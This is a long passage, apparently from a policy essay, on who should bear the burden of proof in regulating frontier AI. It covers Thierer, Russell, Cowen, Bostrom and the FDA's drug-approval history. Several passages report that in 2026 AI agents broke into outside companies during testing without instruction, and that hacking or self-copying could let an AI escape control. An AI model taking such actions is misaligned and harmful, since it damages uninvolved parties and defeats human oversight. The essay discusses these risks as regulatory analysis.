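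The argument from irreversible harm applies to only some AI releases. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but it can't recall a model it has let anyone download. The argument also requires a realistic chance of an irreversible disaster, because people can imagine one for almost any new technology.

### Permissionless innovation

In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to stop them. Those opponents would have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Under his approach, courts could still punish fraud and make negligent companies pay for the harm they do.

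The strongest version of Thierer's case is that people mostly learn what is safe by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose work Thierer draws on, pointed out that a rule against trials without prior proof of safety prevents people from gathering the evidence that could provide that proof. Officials applying such a rule also have good reason to be too cautious, because there will be an inquiry if they approve a product that kills people, but nobody will know whom they could have saved if they block one that would have saved more. Inventors can't easily argue against this caution, because they seldom know what other people will do with an invention. Nobody in 1990, for example, could have listed the benefits of the internet for a licensing board.

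The history of technology seems to count against requiring proof of safety in advance. No aviator in 1903 could have proved that flying was safe. One critic of an AI pause has observed that governments have usually let people sell new technologies and restricted them once the harm was clear, as they did with DDT, asbestos and leaded petrol. The United States did not require proof of safety for new drugs until 1938.

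But the history of leaded petrol counts against Thierer's position. Several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned about the fumes. Robert Kehoe, the industry's chief medical adviser, insisted that the critics had to prove that leaded petrol harmed the public. For decades, most of the research came from his laboratory, which the industry funded. The critics bore the burden of proof but had little access to the evidence. Millions of children breathed in lead while the critics tried to prove the harm, and American drivers could still buy leaded petrol in 1995.

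Aviation suggests a compromise in which inventors are free to experiment on a small scale but must provide evidence of safety once other people are in danger. The Wright brothers mostly risked their own lives, and the US government began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, when planes were already carrying paying passengers. Such a rule would be good for AI if its experiments stayed small, but in the summer of 2026 some of them ended in break-ins at companies that had no part in the tests.

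Thierer makes an exception for technologies that threaten immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. He and Russell therefore disagree more about whether frontier AI falls under the exception than about the general rule. Thierer's argument against requiring developers to prove safety is convincing for a spam filter or a translation program, but much weaker for a system that might escape control, because people might not survive to learn from their mistakes.

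### A rule in two stages

In a 2023 online debate about an AI pause, one participant objected that it seemed circular to justify the burden on developers by saying that AI might kill everyone, when the burden is meant to establish whether it is dangerous. The participant asked who should bear the burden before anyone knew the answer. Someone replied that treating AI as just another technology was like planning to transport dragons as if they were cattle. The objector answered that dragons are known to fly and breathe fire, so anyone worried about them has already met the burden of proof, whereas most arguments about AI were still abstract.

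Another participant then proposed splitting the burden. Critics must first show that a kind of technology could be dangerous, and then its makers must show that each system is safe. For example, someone who knew only that scientists were refining ore would have no reason to worry. But once physicists had explained how a chain reaction could cause a huge explosion, the makers of nuclear weapons should have had to show, before the first bomb test, that an accident was unlikely.

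Under the two-stage rule, critics of a technology must first produce evidence that it is dangerous (the burden of production), and its makers must then show that it is safe (the burden of persuasion). This avoids the circularity of assuming the danger that the makers are asked to disprove. The law on self-defence splits the burden in a similar way.

The objector agreed that the proposal made sense, but thought it was a reason to approve AI systems one by one rather than pause development, because a pause would require developers to prove that AI in general is safe. Others replied that the two policies differ mostly in wording if a pause exempts any developer who can prove that a system is safe. That is right in principle, but the policies would differ in practice if no developer could win an exemption.

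The reach of such a rule also depends on how it defines the technology it covers. A rule for all AI would require the makers of chess programs to prove their programs safe, while a rule for superintelligence would cover nothing now on sale. Miotti and Wasil define the technology by the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure, but they concede that regulators would have to keep revising the limit as new techniques make models more capable for the same computation. A definition based on what a system can do, such as breaking into well-defended computers without help, would be closer to the danger, but a model would have to be tested before anyone knew whether the rule applied to it.

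### Whether critics have met their burden, and who decides

The participant who proposed the two-stage rule thought that critics of AI had already met their burden, and cited surveys of experts. Surveys alone are weak support because they report opinions. The case is much stronger now, because the incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can attack outsiders without being told to. Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training afterwards to improve safety. This is better evidence of danger than a warning alone, because the companies would rather have avoided the delay.

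Critics have shown that frontier AI agents can seriously harm bystanders. They have also shown a possible path to extinction, but its probability is still disputed. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* observes that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. Those who hold the second view have conceded that the technology could be dangerous, but they disagree about what should follow from that.

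"Could be dangerous" is too vague a standard on its own, because it also covers kitchen knives. How much evidence critics need should depend on what developers would have to do as a result, and a requirement that no developer can meet is in effect a ban. Critics have shown enough to justify requiring disclosure and outside testing, which cost little. Whether they have shown enough to justify a ban depends on how likely the danger is, which is disputed, and on whether a ban would work.

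The online debate did not settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each kind of harm, while Miotti and Wasil would leave the decision to an international body. AI companies have their own proposals. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes a Politico report on a bill that Anthropic drafted, and calls the bill "a bad joke". The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. This appears to require the government to prove that a particular model is dangerous, the reverse of what the two-stage rule requires.

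A legislature seems the best judge of whether a kind of AI is dangerous enough to need proof of safety, because that is partly a decision about which risks the public will bear. This would also answer the complaint that nobody has consented to those risks. An expert regulator should judge particular models, because that takes technical knowledge. Legislators may be as wrong about AI as many people are about genetically modified food, which is a reason to make them publish their evidence and reconsider it regularly.

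### If nobody knows how to prove safety

The most serious objection to the rule is that no developer could satisfy it. Yampolskiy admits that his standard is very high. He compares it to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone, and says the best we can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". Almost any system could meet that weaker standard, including one that would probably cause harm.

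Miotti and Wasil suggest that a company might show that its model cannot deceive people on its own, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But Miotti concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

Critics argue that requiring developers to show their systems are safe would ban AI development if officials enforced the rule literally. If the rule were relaxed, they say, officials might accept documents thousands of pages long that only large companies could afford to write, or proof of a narrow claim, such as that a model never prints a racial slur.

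Russell's minimum version does not fully avoid this. He agrees that "safe" is too ill-defined to be a legal requirement, and asks developers to prove at least that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, including copying themselves, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. The ban on break-ins is well chosen, since hacking is one way an AI could escape control. But nobody can prove that today's chatbots will never say something false and damaging about a real person. Taken literally, that requirement would remove all of them from the market over a harm for which victims can already sue.

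AI companies object that they don't know how to comply with any requirement about risk. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a question session, Russell replied that this argument would not be well received for nuclear power. He is right that a company's inability to show a system is safe is no reason to allow it. If the danger is probable enough, stopping is the correct decision. But supporters of the rule would then be defending a ban, and would have to count everything people would lose from it. They could not also present the rule as ordinary product safety, since ordinary safety rules are tolerable largely because most products can pass.

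Russell also offers a more modest standard, which would require developers to show that the risk is below a fixed limit. The New World reports his comparison with nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. For extinction, the Stellar Moments summary gives his limit as perhaps one in 100 million a year. This standard is more reasonable than requiring certainty, but developers are no closer to meeting it. Even for an event they could safely test repeatedly, they would need about 300 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance was below one in 100 million. They cannot safely run even one trial for extinction, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk over the next few months, let alone a year.

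Developers can sometimes show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is much easier than showing that a model capable of causing one would not do so. A rule that accepted such evidence would allow many systems, so it would not amount to a general ban. But the rule would become harder to satisfy as models improved, and a company whose next model was strong enough to be dangerous would have to wait until someone found another way to show that it was safe.

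## Which state of affairs counts as the status quo

If developers cannot show that a system is safe and critics cannot show that it is dangerous, what happens depends on the default. Whately's default was to leave things as they are and make whoever wants a change argue for it. But people debating an AI pause mean three different things by "the status quo".

They may mean the present state of the world, in which nobody has built superintelligence. They may mean the present course, on which companies develop more capable AI about as fast as they can. Or they may mean the present legal rule, under which a company can generally build a more capable model without asking permission, even where statutes attach duties to doing so. Who is asking for a change depends on which they mean:

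| | Present state: no superintelligence | Present course: rapid development | Present rule: development permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies carry on | Changes it, if they succeed | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Companies agree to pause | Keeps it | Changes it | Keeps it |
| Government orders a pause | Keeps it | Changes it | Changes it |

The middle row is no longer hypothetical. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down and other major developers backed him. If the companies slowed down by agreement, they would change the course of development without changing the law. A licensing law that immediately gave every company a licence would do the reverse.

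People often switch between these meanings. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), in which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute describes its campaign against superintelligence, reports a poll in which only 5% of Americans supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". Here the status quo is the legal rule, which the institute wants to change. But the institute can also say that it is defending the status quo, meaning the state of the world, against companies that want to build something new.

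### Why a status quo might deserve a presumption

Some of the preference for the status quo is a bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply chose to keep it, and under 6% wanted the cheaper, unreliable service. Among customers with the unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and under 6% wanted the reliable one. So whichever side of the AI risk debate gets people to see its preferred outcome as the status quo will probably gain support that its arguments don't justify.

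There are also good reasons to favour what already exists, but they don't support all three meanings equally.

One reason to favor the status quo is that people have tested it. Humans have survived without superintelligence for their whole history, which is good evidence that they could survive another decade without it (though they have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years). The present course of AI development has a much shorter record, and each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, so surviving the last model is weak evidence that we will survive the next. Light regulation, the current legal rule, has been in force for longer. In Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball argues that it worked well for computers, the internet and software. That is a good reason to keep the rule for similar products, but proponents of stricter rules deny that superintelligence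 would be similar.

Another reason is that people rely on what exists. Workers train for jobs they expect to find, and governments depend on taxing wages, so this reason also favours a world without superintelligence. AI companies and their investors, however, have built data centres they expect to use, so they rely on the present course and the present rule. Such reliance seems to justify notice or compensation more than a permanent right to continue. If a pause applied only to more capable models, people who use today's models would lose nothing they now have.

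Change also takes money and effort. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. Superintelligence would probably force people to reorganise far more than a pause would. A pause would still leave expensive equipment idle, and a pause imposed by law would need officials to enforce it.

How harmful a change is also depends on whether people can reverse it. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who leads the surveys of AI researchers, argues that a society that stopped developing AI would probably not stay stopped for an extremely long time. Her reason is that if AI is as good as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget that they could go back to it. She may be too confident. For more than 30 years after the late 1970s, nobody in the United States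 started building a new commercial nuclear reactor. But construction did eventually resume, whereas extinction could not be reversed.

These reasons support a fairly strong presumption in favour of the present state of the world, but hardly any in favour of its present course. The legal rule deserves a presumption in its favour when applied to ordinary software. However, a presumption in favour of the present state is useful only if that state can last, which Tyler Cowen denies, and is tolerable while it does, which Nick Bostrom denies.

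### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for a debate about making people more intelligent. Many people think that would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. Most of them would also object to making people less intelligent, so they seem to believe that human intelligence happens to be at the best level, or at least better than any level close to it. Under the test, they have to explain why. If they can't, they should suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity such as intelligence can take many values, and that very few of these are better than all the values close to them.

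The test can also be applied to the speed of AI development:

1. Choose a quantity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating the time at which AI passes a specified level of capability. Suppose that on the present course AI will pass some level in 2030.
2. Consider a small delay, to 2031. A critic of the delay says it would be bad overall, because sick people would wait longer for cures.
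3. Consider the opposite change, in which governments spend enough to bring the date forward to 2029. The same critic says this would also be bad, because safety researchers would have less time.
4. The critic now has to explain why 2030 is better than either.

The status quo might be best because some process has already selected the best value. Bostrom and Ord accept this explanation for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because evolution would have removed hearts that were much too large or too small. Competition between companies helps to set the speed of AI development, but it doesn't select for the speed that is best for everyone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which suggests that development is too fast. But innovators keep only a small share of the benefits they create,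 which suggests that companies may invest too little. These two distortions are very unlikely to cancel out exactly.

The critic could also say they object to the means of slowing down, such as a powerful new regulator, and not to the slower speed. One way to check this is to ask how they would react if an earthquake closed the main chip factories and delayed AI by a year without any new law. If they would be relieved, their objection is to the regulator. If they would want governments to pay to make up the lost year, they think faster is better and should probably favour speeding up now. A critic who would have neither reaction may just be attached to whatever speed is normal.

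The reversal test can't determine whether AI development should go faster or slower. People who want either change pass it, because they don't think the present speed is best. The test is also of little use for judging large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote, because a wide range of values is much more likely to contain the best one. So a person can consistently reject both a crash programme and a ban with no end date. The test doesn't apply to whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, because that question has only two answers and so no neighbouring values to compare.

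### Cowen on radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay first published in March 2023, Cowen (2023) argues that the world is about to change whatever anyone does about AI. He writes that most living Americans have known only a period of American dominance without radical technological change. In his view, AI is now bringing such change, and American dominance may end soon too.

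Cowen thinks nobody can predict where such changes lead, so he recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific long-term scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. His example is the printing press, whose effects nobody foresaw. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he would still choose to have it. He also distrusts long arguments for catastrophe. He thinks people who keep arguing about the future tend to become more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together.

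He then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table." People will face radical uncertainty with or without more advanced AI, he argues, so they may as well have its benefits. He expects AI to make intelligence more widely available, help with other existential risks and prolong America's lead over China. He sees no prospect of international cooperation to slow it down. He also supports AI safety research and has funded some.

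The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considers three candidates.

One argument is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so people should assume AI won't unless there is strong evidence that it will. In response, Alexander imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. There is no record of such visits from which to estimate the danger, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. Someone could point out that about a hundred major inventions have failed to kill everyone. Alexander could answer that about a dozen times a more intelligent species of early human has appeared and wiped out its predecessor, though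 this simplifies the fossil record. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and Alexander says Cowen has not given one.

Another candidate for the default is a probability of extinction of about 1%, on the grounds that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. This calculation works only if all the outcomes are equally likely. If an alien ship came to Earth, the same method would let anyone make it seem safer by inventing more harmless reasons for its visit, such as research, missionary work or trade for uranium.

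The last position is that people should give a danger no weight until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people and told everyone to relax. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way.

Alexander adds that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs an argument. He estimates a 33% chance that AI causes extinction, and asks what probability Cowen means by calling it a "distant possibility".

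Alexander's main point is correct. A reader of another reply, *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, observed that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Uncertainty therefore counts against both Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of doom and Ball's 0.01%. But the 50% rule is a mistake for the same reason that the 1% calculation is, because ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular number. Under that rule, someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give a 50% chance to each of extinction, a golden age and nothing much changing, which adds up to 150%.

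Alexander never answers the best part of Cowen's essay, the claim that stasis is not an option. If both futures are uncertain, uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer either, but one can still be much more dangerous. People have lived through the decline of many great powers but never through the arrival of superintelligence. Facing one danger is also no reason to add another. And people who are very uncertain have more to gain from waiting, because they may learn something before they commit. This assumes that they can resume later and that no rival will go ahead in the meantime.

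Cowen's argument therefore depends heavily on his doubts about cooperation, and some events since 2023 support those doubts while others weaken them. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) says that world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In the same month, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China was calling the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic".

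### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition on 22 October 2025. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon as a supporter, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports over 50,000 signatures.

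A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports building it would make "not built" the default. Nobody could build it if scientists remained divided, or if they agreed that it was safe but the public objected. Developers would bear the burden of persuasion and would have to convince both scientists and the public.

The signatories disagree about whether this is a ban. Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with a temporary pause. In practice, the answer depends on whether developers could ever meet the conditions, and the statement doesn't set a threshold for either condition or name anyone to judge them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political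 theorist Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, decide how fast frontier AI should advance. Such an assembly could perhaps judge public buy-in, but it could hardly judge scientific consensus.

Small differences in wording could matter too. The 2025 statement asks for consensus that superintelligence "will" be developed safely, while *Say No To Reckless AI*, a later declaration, asks for consensus that it "can" be. Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory could develop it safely and still expect that the companies actually racing to build it will not.

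In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a reader of Zvi's asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions. Very few can have met them in advance, but the public has occasionally had this kind of veto. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, but voters narrowly refused to let it open in 1978, and it has never operated.

Ball's main criticism is that nobody can show superintelligence to be safe without building at least large parts of it. A prohibition that lasts until superintelligence is shown to be safe therefore needs an exception for whoever does the research. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his conclusion that this would require a "sanctioned venue and institution", probably under a group of governments that already have armies and police. He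 calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". In a later exchange that Zvi reproduces, Ball says that the "until proven safe" part worries him, and that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised, because he assumed that part was meant to win over people like Ball.

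Ball also objects that a law would have to define superintelligence. He told Tegmark he expects that by about 2030 AI will have largely solved mathematics and be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, without being dangerous. A law with a careless definition would ban it. Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence, only the harms that companies must show their systems will not cause. That is a sensible way to write a law, but it amounts to the licensing regime that he and Ball went on to argue about, and it has all the difficulties of proving safety.

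Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, treated the statement as a call to stop AI altogether. Zvi answers that it would not restrict AI other than superintelligence, and that people who think superintelligence is many years away should expect the statement to have little effect until then.

Ball has found a real problem with the statement. If only a finished superintelligence could provide the evidence, the condition about scientific consensus would be impossible to meet without breaking the prohibition. But researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems. If they can't control those, they have a good reason to keep the prohibition without anyone building a stronger system. It is also unclear why the exception should go to a single institution. Many laboratories study the most dangerous viruses under strict rules, and governments could license several AI laboratories similarly.

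### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the risk widely known, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a world without superintelligence is also deadly for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He says the choice is therefore not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". Russell and others have compared developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

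His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

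(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%.

The 97% figure can mislead because, at a risk just below it, everyone would almost certainly die, and the average lifespan would look acceptable only because of a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Bostrom himself says few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His later models account for this reluctance and include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In these models, it is usually best to launch at once if the risk is low and to wait for up to a few years if it is higher. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, it is best never to launch.

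Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely. His proposal fits Ball's view that researchers need to build the system to learn whether it is safe, and it is nearly the opposite of the 2025 statement, which would stop developers before they had anything to test. But nobody knows whether research would speed up this way. The plan also depends on the finished system being reasonably safe during the pause, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

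Bostrom's baseline doesn't rule out a pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay would mean at most about 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. If only the number of lives matters, the delay is justified when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because superintelligence would not immediately prevent every death. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by nearly 8 points. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against a ban with no end date than against a short pause, though someone would still have to show that a short pause would make AI safer.

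The baseline might also become less deadly. Tegmark wants companies to build controllable AI tools for medicine instead of superintelligence. If such tools worked, people could wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees, saying that if we were confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

The calculation also leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says the best timing depends on important factors the paper does not cover. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Even people who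 care only about those alive today may disagree about the baseline, since a healthy 20-year-old can wait for safer AI much more easily than someone who is 80 or seriously ill.

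## The analogy with drug approval

Drug regulators also have to weigh people who can't wait against people whom a hasty decision would harm. The United States relies on *premarket approval*, which means that a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence for it. Akash Wasil has used the US drug regulator, the FDA, as a model for regulating AI. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called for something similar in October 2026. For a few weeks the idea seemed to have support in the White House. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) quotes the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who wanted advanced models proven safe "just like an FDA drug". The executive order that followed in June was much weaker. According to PBS's *Trump signs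 executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), it lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees.

American law has assigned the burden of proof for medicines in several ways, which differ most in what happens when the regulator says nothing.

### What the regulator's silence meant

Before 1938 a company could sell a new drug without telling any federal agency. Smith, who ran the FDA's New Drug Branch in the 1950s, writes in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* that federal law gave the company no responsibility for the drug's safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, says the company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained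 diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. According to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, Massengill had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs that contain alcohol.

Congress had been arguing about a new drug law since 1933, and the deaths convinced it that the law should cover the safety of new drugs. Under the 1938 Act, a company had to submit an application with reports of its safety tests before it could sell a new drug. The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, to the 180th day at the latest. Officials could refuse an application because the tests failed to show that the drug was safe, or because they had too little information to tell, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous.

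So the 1938 Act had two defaults. An application failed if officials studied it and remained unconvinced, but it took effect if they never got round to studying it. Smith reports that companies had filed 10,350 applications by January 1956, of which 7,365 had taken effect. Companies had withdrawn about 500, usually because the FDA objected that they had not shown the drug to be safe.

The second default nearly let thalidomide through. The sedative was already on sale in dozens of countries when the American company Merrell applied in 1960 to sell it in the United States. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was one of a handful of medical officers at the FDA. Merrell relied on testimonials and the drug's use abroad, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Kelsey wanted evidence about long-term toxicity. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026)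 recounts that she asked for more data every sixty days, while the company visited her office and phoned incessantly. Each request restarted the clock. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in what turned out to be thousands of babies (FDA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*).

The 1938 rule had worked only because one official kept objecting. If she had let a single deadline pass, Merrell could have sold the drug legally. The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* gave the FDA 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, but kept the drug off the market if the FDA missed the deadline.

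The 1962 law also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. This requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It came from earlier Senate hearings on drug prices and exaggerated claims, and public alarm about thalidomide gave its supporters the chance to pass it. Laws that follow a disaster often contain remedies for other problems, and an AI law passed in a hurry probably would too.

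### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company that wants to sell a new drug starts with laboratory and animal tests. It must then give the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people, and show that the results justify the risk to them. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives this material unless the agency halts it. The FDA can do so if the risk to participants is unreasonable, or if the company has provided too little information to judge the risk. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and participants must consent.

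Human trials usually have three phases. In the first, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In the second, up to a few hundred patients take it, and the company looks for signs that it works and for common side effects. The third usually involves hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, so that any large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, although each company thought its drug was promising enough to test.

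After the trials, the company applies for approval. It must show that the drug is safe for the use described on its label and provide substantial evidence that it works. *Certified Safe* puts the FDA's review at six to ten months, during which the agency's experts can inspect the company's data and facilities.

The burden shifts slightly toward the FDA after approval. The company must keep reporting side effects, but the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts. To withdraw approval on safety grounds, the FDA needs new evidence and must offer a hearing. The law allows withdrawal if the old and new evidence together no longer show that the drug is safe, so the FDA doesn't have to prove it dangerous. In effect, the FDA bears a burden of production, while the company keeps the burden of persuasion.

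| Stage | What the company must show | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First human trial | Earlier tests justify the risk to participants | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| Sale | The drug is safe for its labelled use and works | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | The drug still appears safe if new evidence raises doubts | The drug stays on the market |

The rule for starting trials resembles the 1938 Act more than the 1962 law. This makes sense because a first trial exposes a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, while a drug on sale may reach millions.

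### Dietary supplements and ephedra

The rule for dietary supplements is almost the opposite of the rule for drugs. A 1994 law lets companies sell supplements without approval, and the government bears the burden of proof if it wants to remove one as unsafe. Before selling a supplement with a new ingredient, a company usually has to notify the FDA 75 days ahead and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

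Ephedra is a herb containing stimulants that raise blood pressure, and millions of Americans took it to lose weight. By the mid-1990s the FDA had hundreds of reports of heart attacks, strokes and other harm in people who had taken it. The agency proposed a limit on the dose in 1997, but withdrew most of the proposal in 2000 after congressional auditors criticised the evidence. Individual reports could not show how often ephedra caused the harm, and nobody had to run the trials that might have shown it. The leading seller, Metabolife, had received more than 13,000 complaints from customers, which it did not give the FDA until 2002. A 23-year-old baseball player, Steve Bechler, died in 2003 after taking ephedra, and the FDA banned the supplements the following year. A manufacturer sued and won in a lower court, but the government won on appeal in 2006.

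As with leaded petrol, the side that had to prove harm lacked much of the evidence. In 2006 Congress reduced this problem by requiring supplement companies to report serious side effects, without requiring approval before sale. A similar reporting rule for AI would cost little. Most supplements are far less dangerous than ephedra, so the ephedra case doesn't show that all of them should go through drug trials. Few companies would pay for a large trial of vitamin C, because any competitor could then sell it too.

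### Drug lag

Critics of the 1962 law soon argued that it was keeping good drugs from patients. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and he estimated that the law cost patients more than it saved them. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that British doctors got many drugs sooner, a difference he called the "drug lag".

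*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written in response to Hassett, draws on this literature. It gives the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA approved years after European regulators, and cites estimates that the delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It calls the people who died waiting an "invisible graveyard", for which officials rarely take the blame.

The delays were real, but the early studies probably exaggerate the law's effect. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries without such a law. Some of the missing drugs were also less valuable than they seemed. Wardell thought one beta blocker, practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Britain had approved it, but stopped its general use in the mid-1970s because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens.

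The lag was also avoidable even with the burden of proof on companies. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has aimed to meet deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. By the 2000s the United States usually approved new drugs before Europe did. The FDA was first to approve 64% of the new drugs that reached both markets between 2001 and 2010.

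These gains came from shortening the review, which takes up only a small part of the 10 to 15 years that *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites for developing a drug. Most of that time goes to research and trials, some of which companies would do even without a regulator, because doctors want evidence too.

AI models become outdated much faster than drugs. The article observes that they often last only 10 to 15 months, so a ten-month review could take nearly as long as the product lasts. If every model spent ten months in review while developers kept working, users would have models about ten months behind the best ones, which need not mean losing most of the benefit of AI. The harm would depend on what the newer models could do that the older ones couldn't. It would be slight for a writing assistant, but it could be serious if the newer model were much better at finding security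 flaws before criminals did.

### How strict a trial should be

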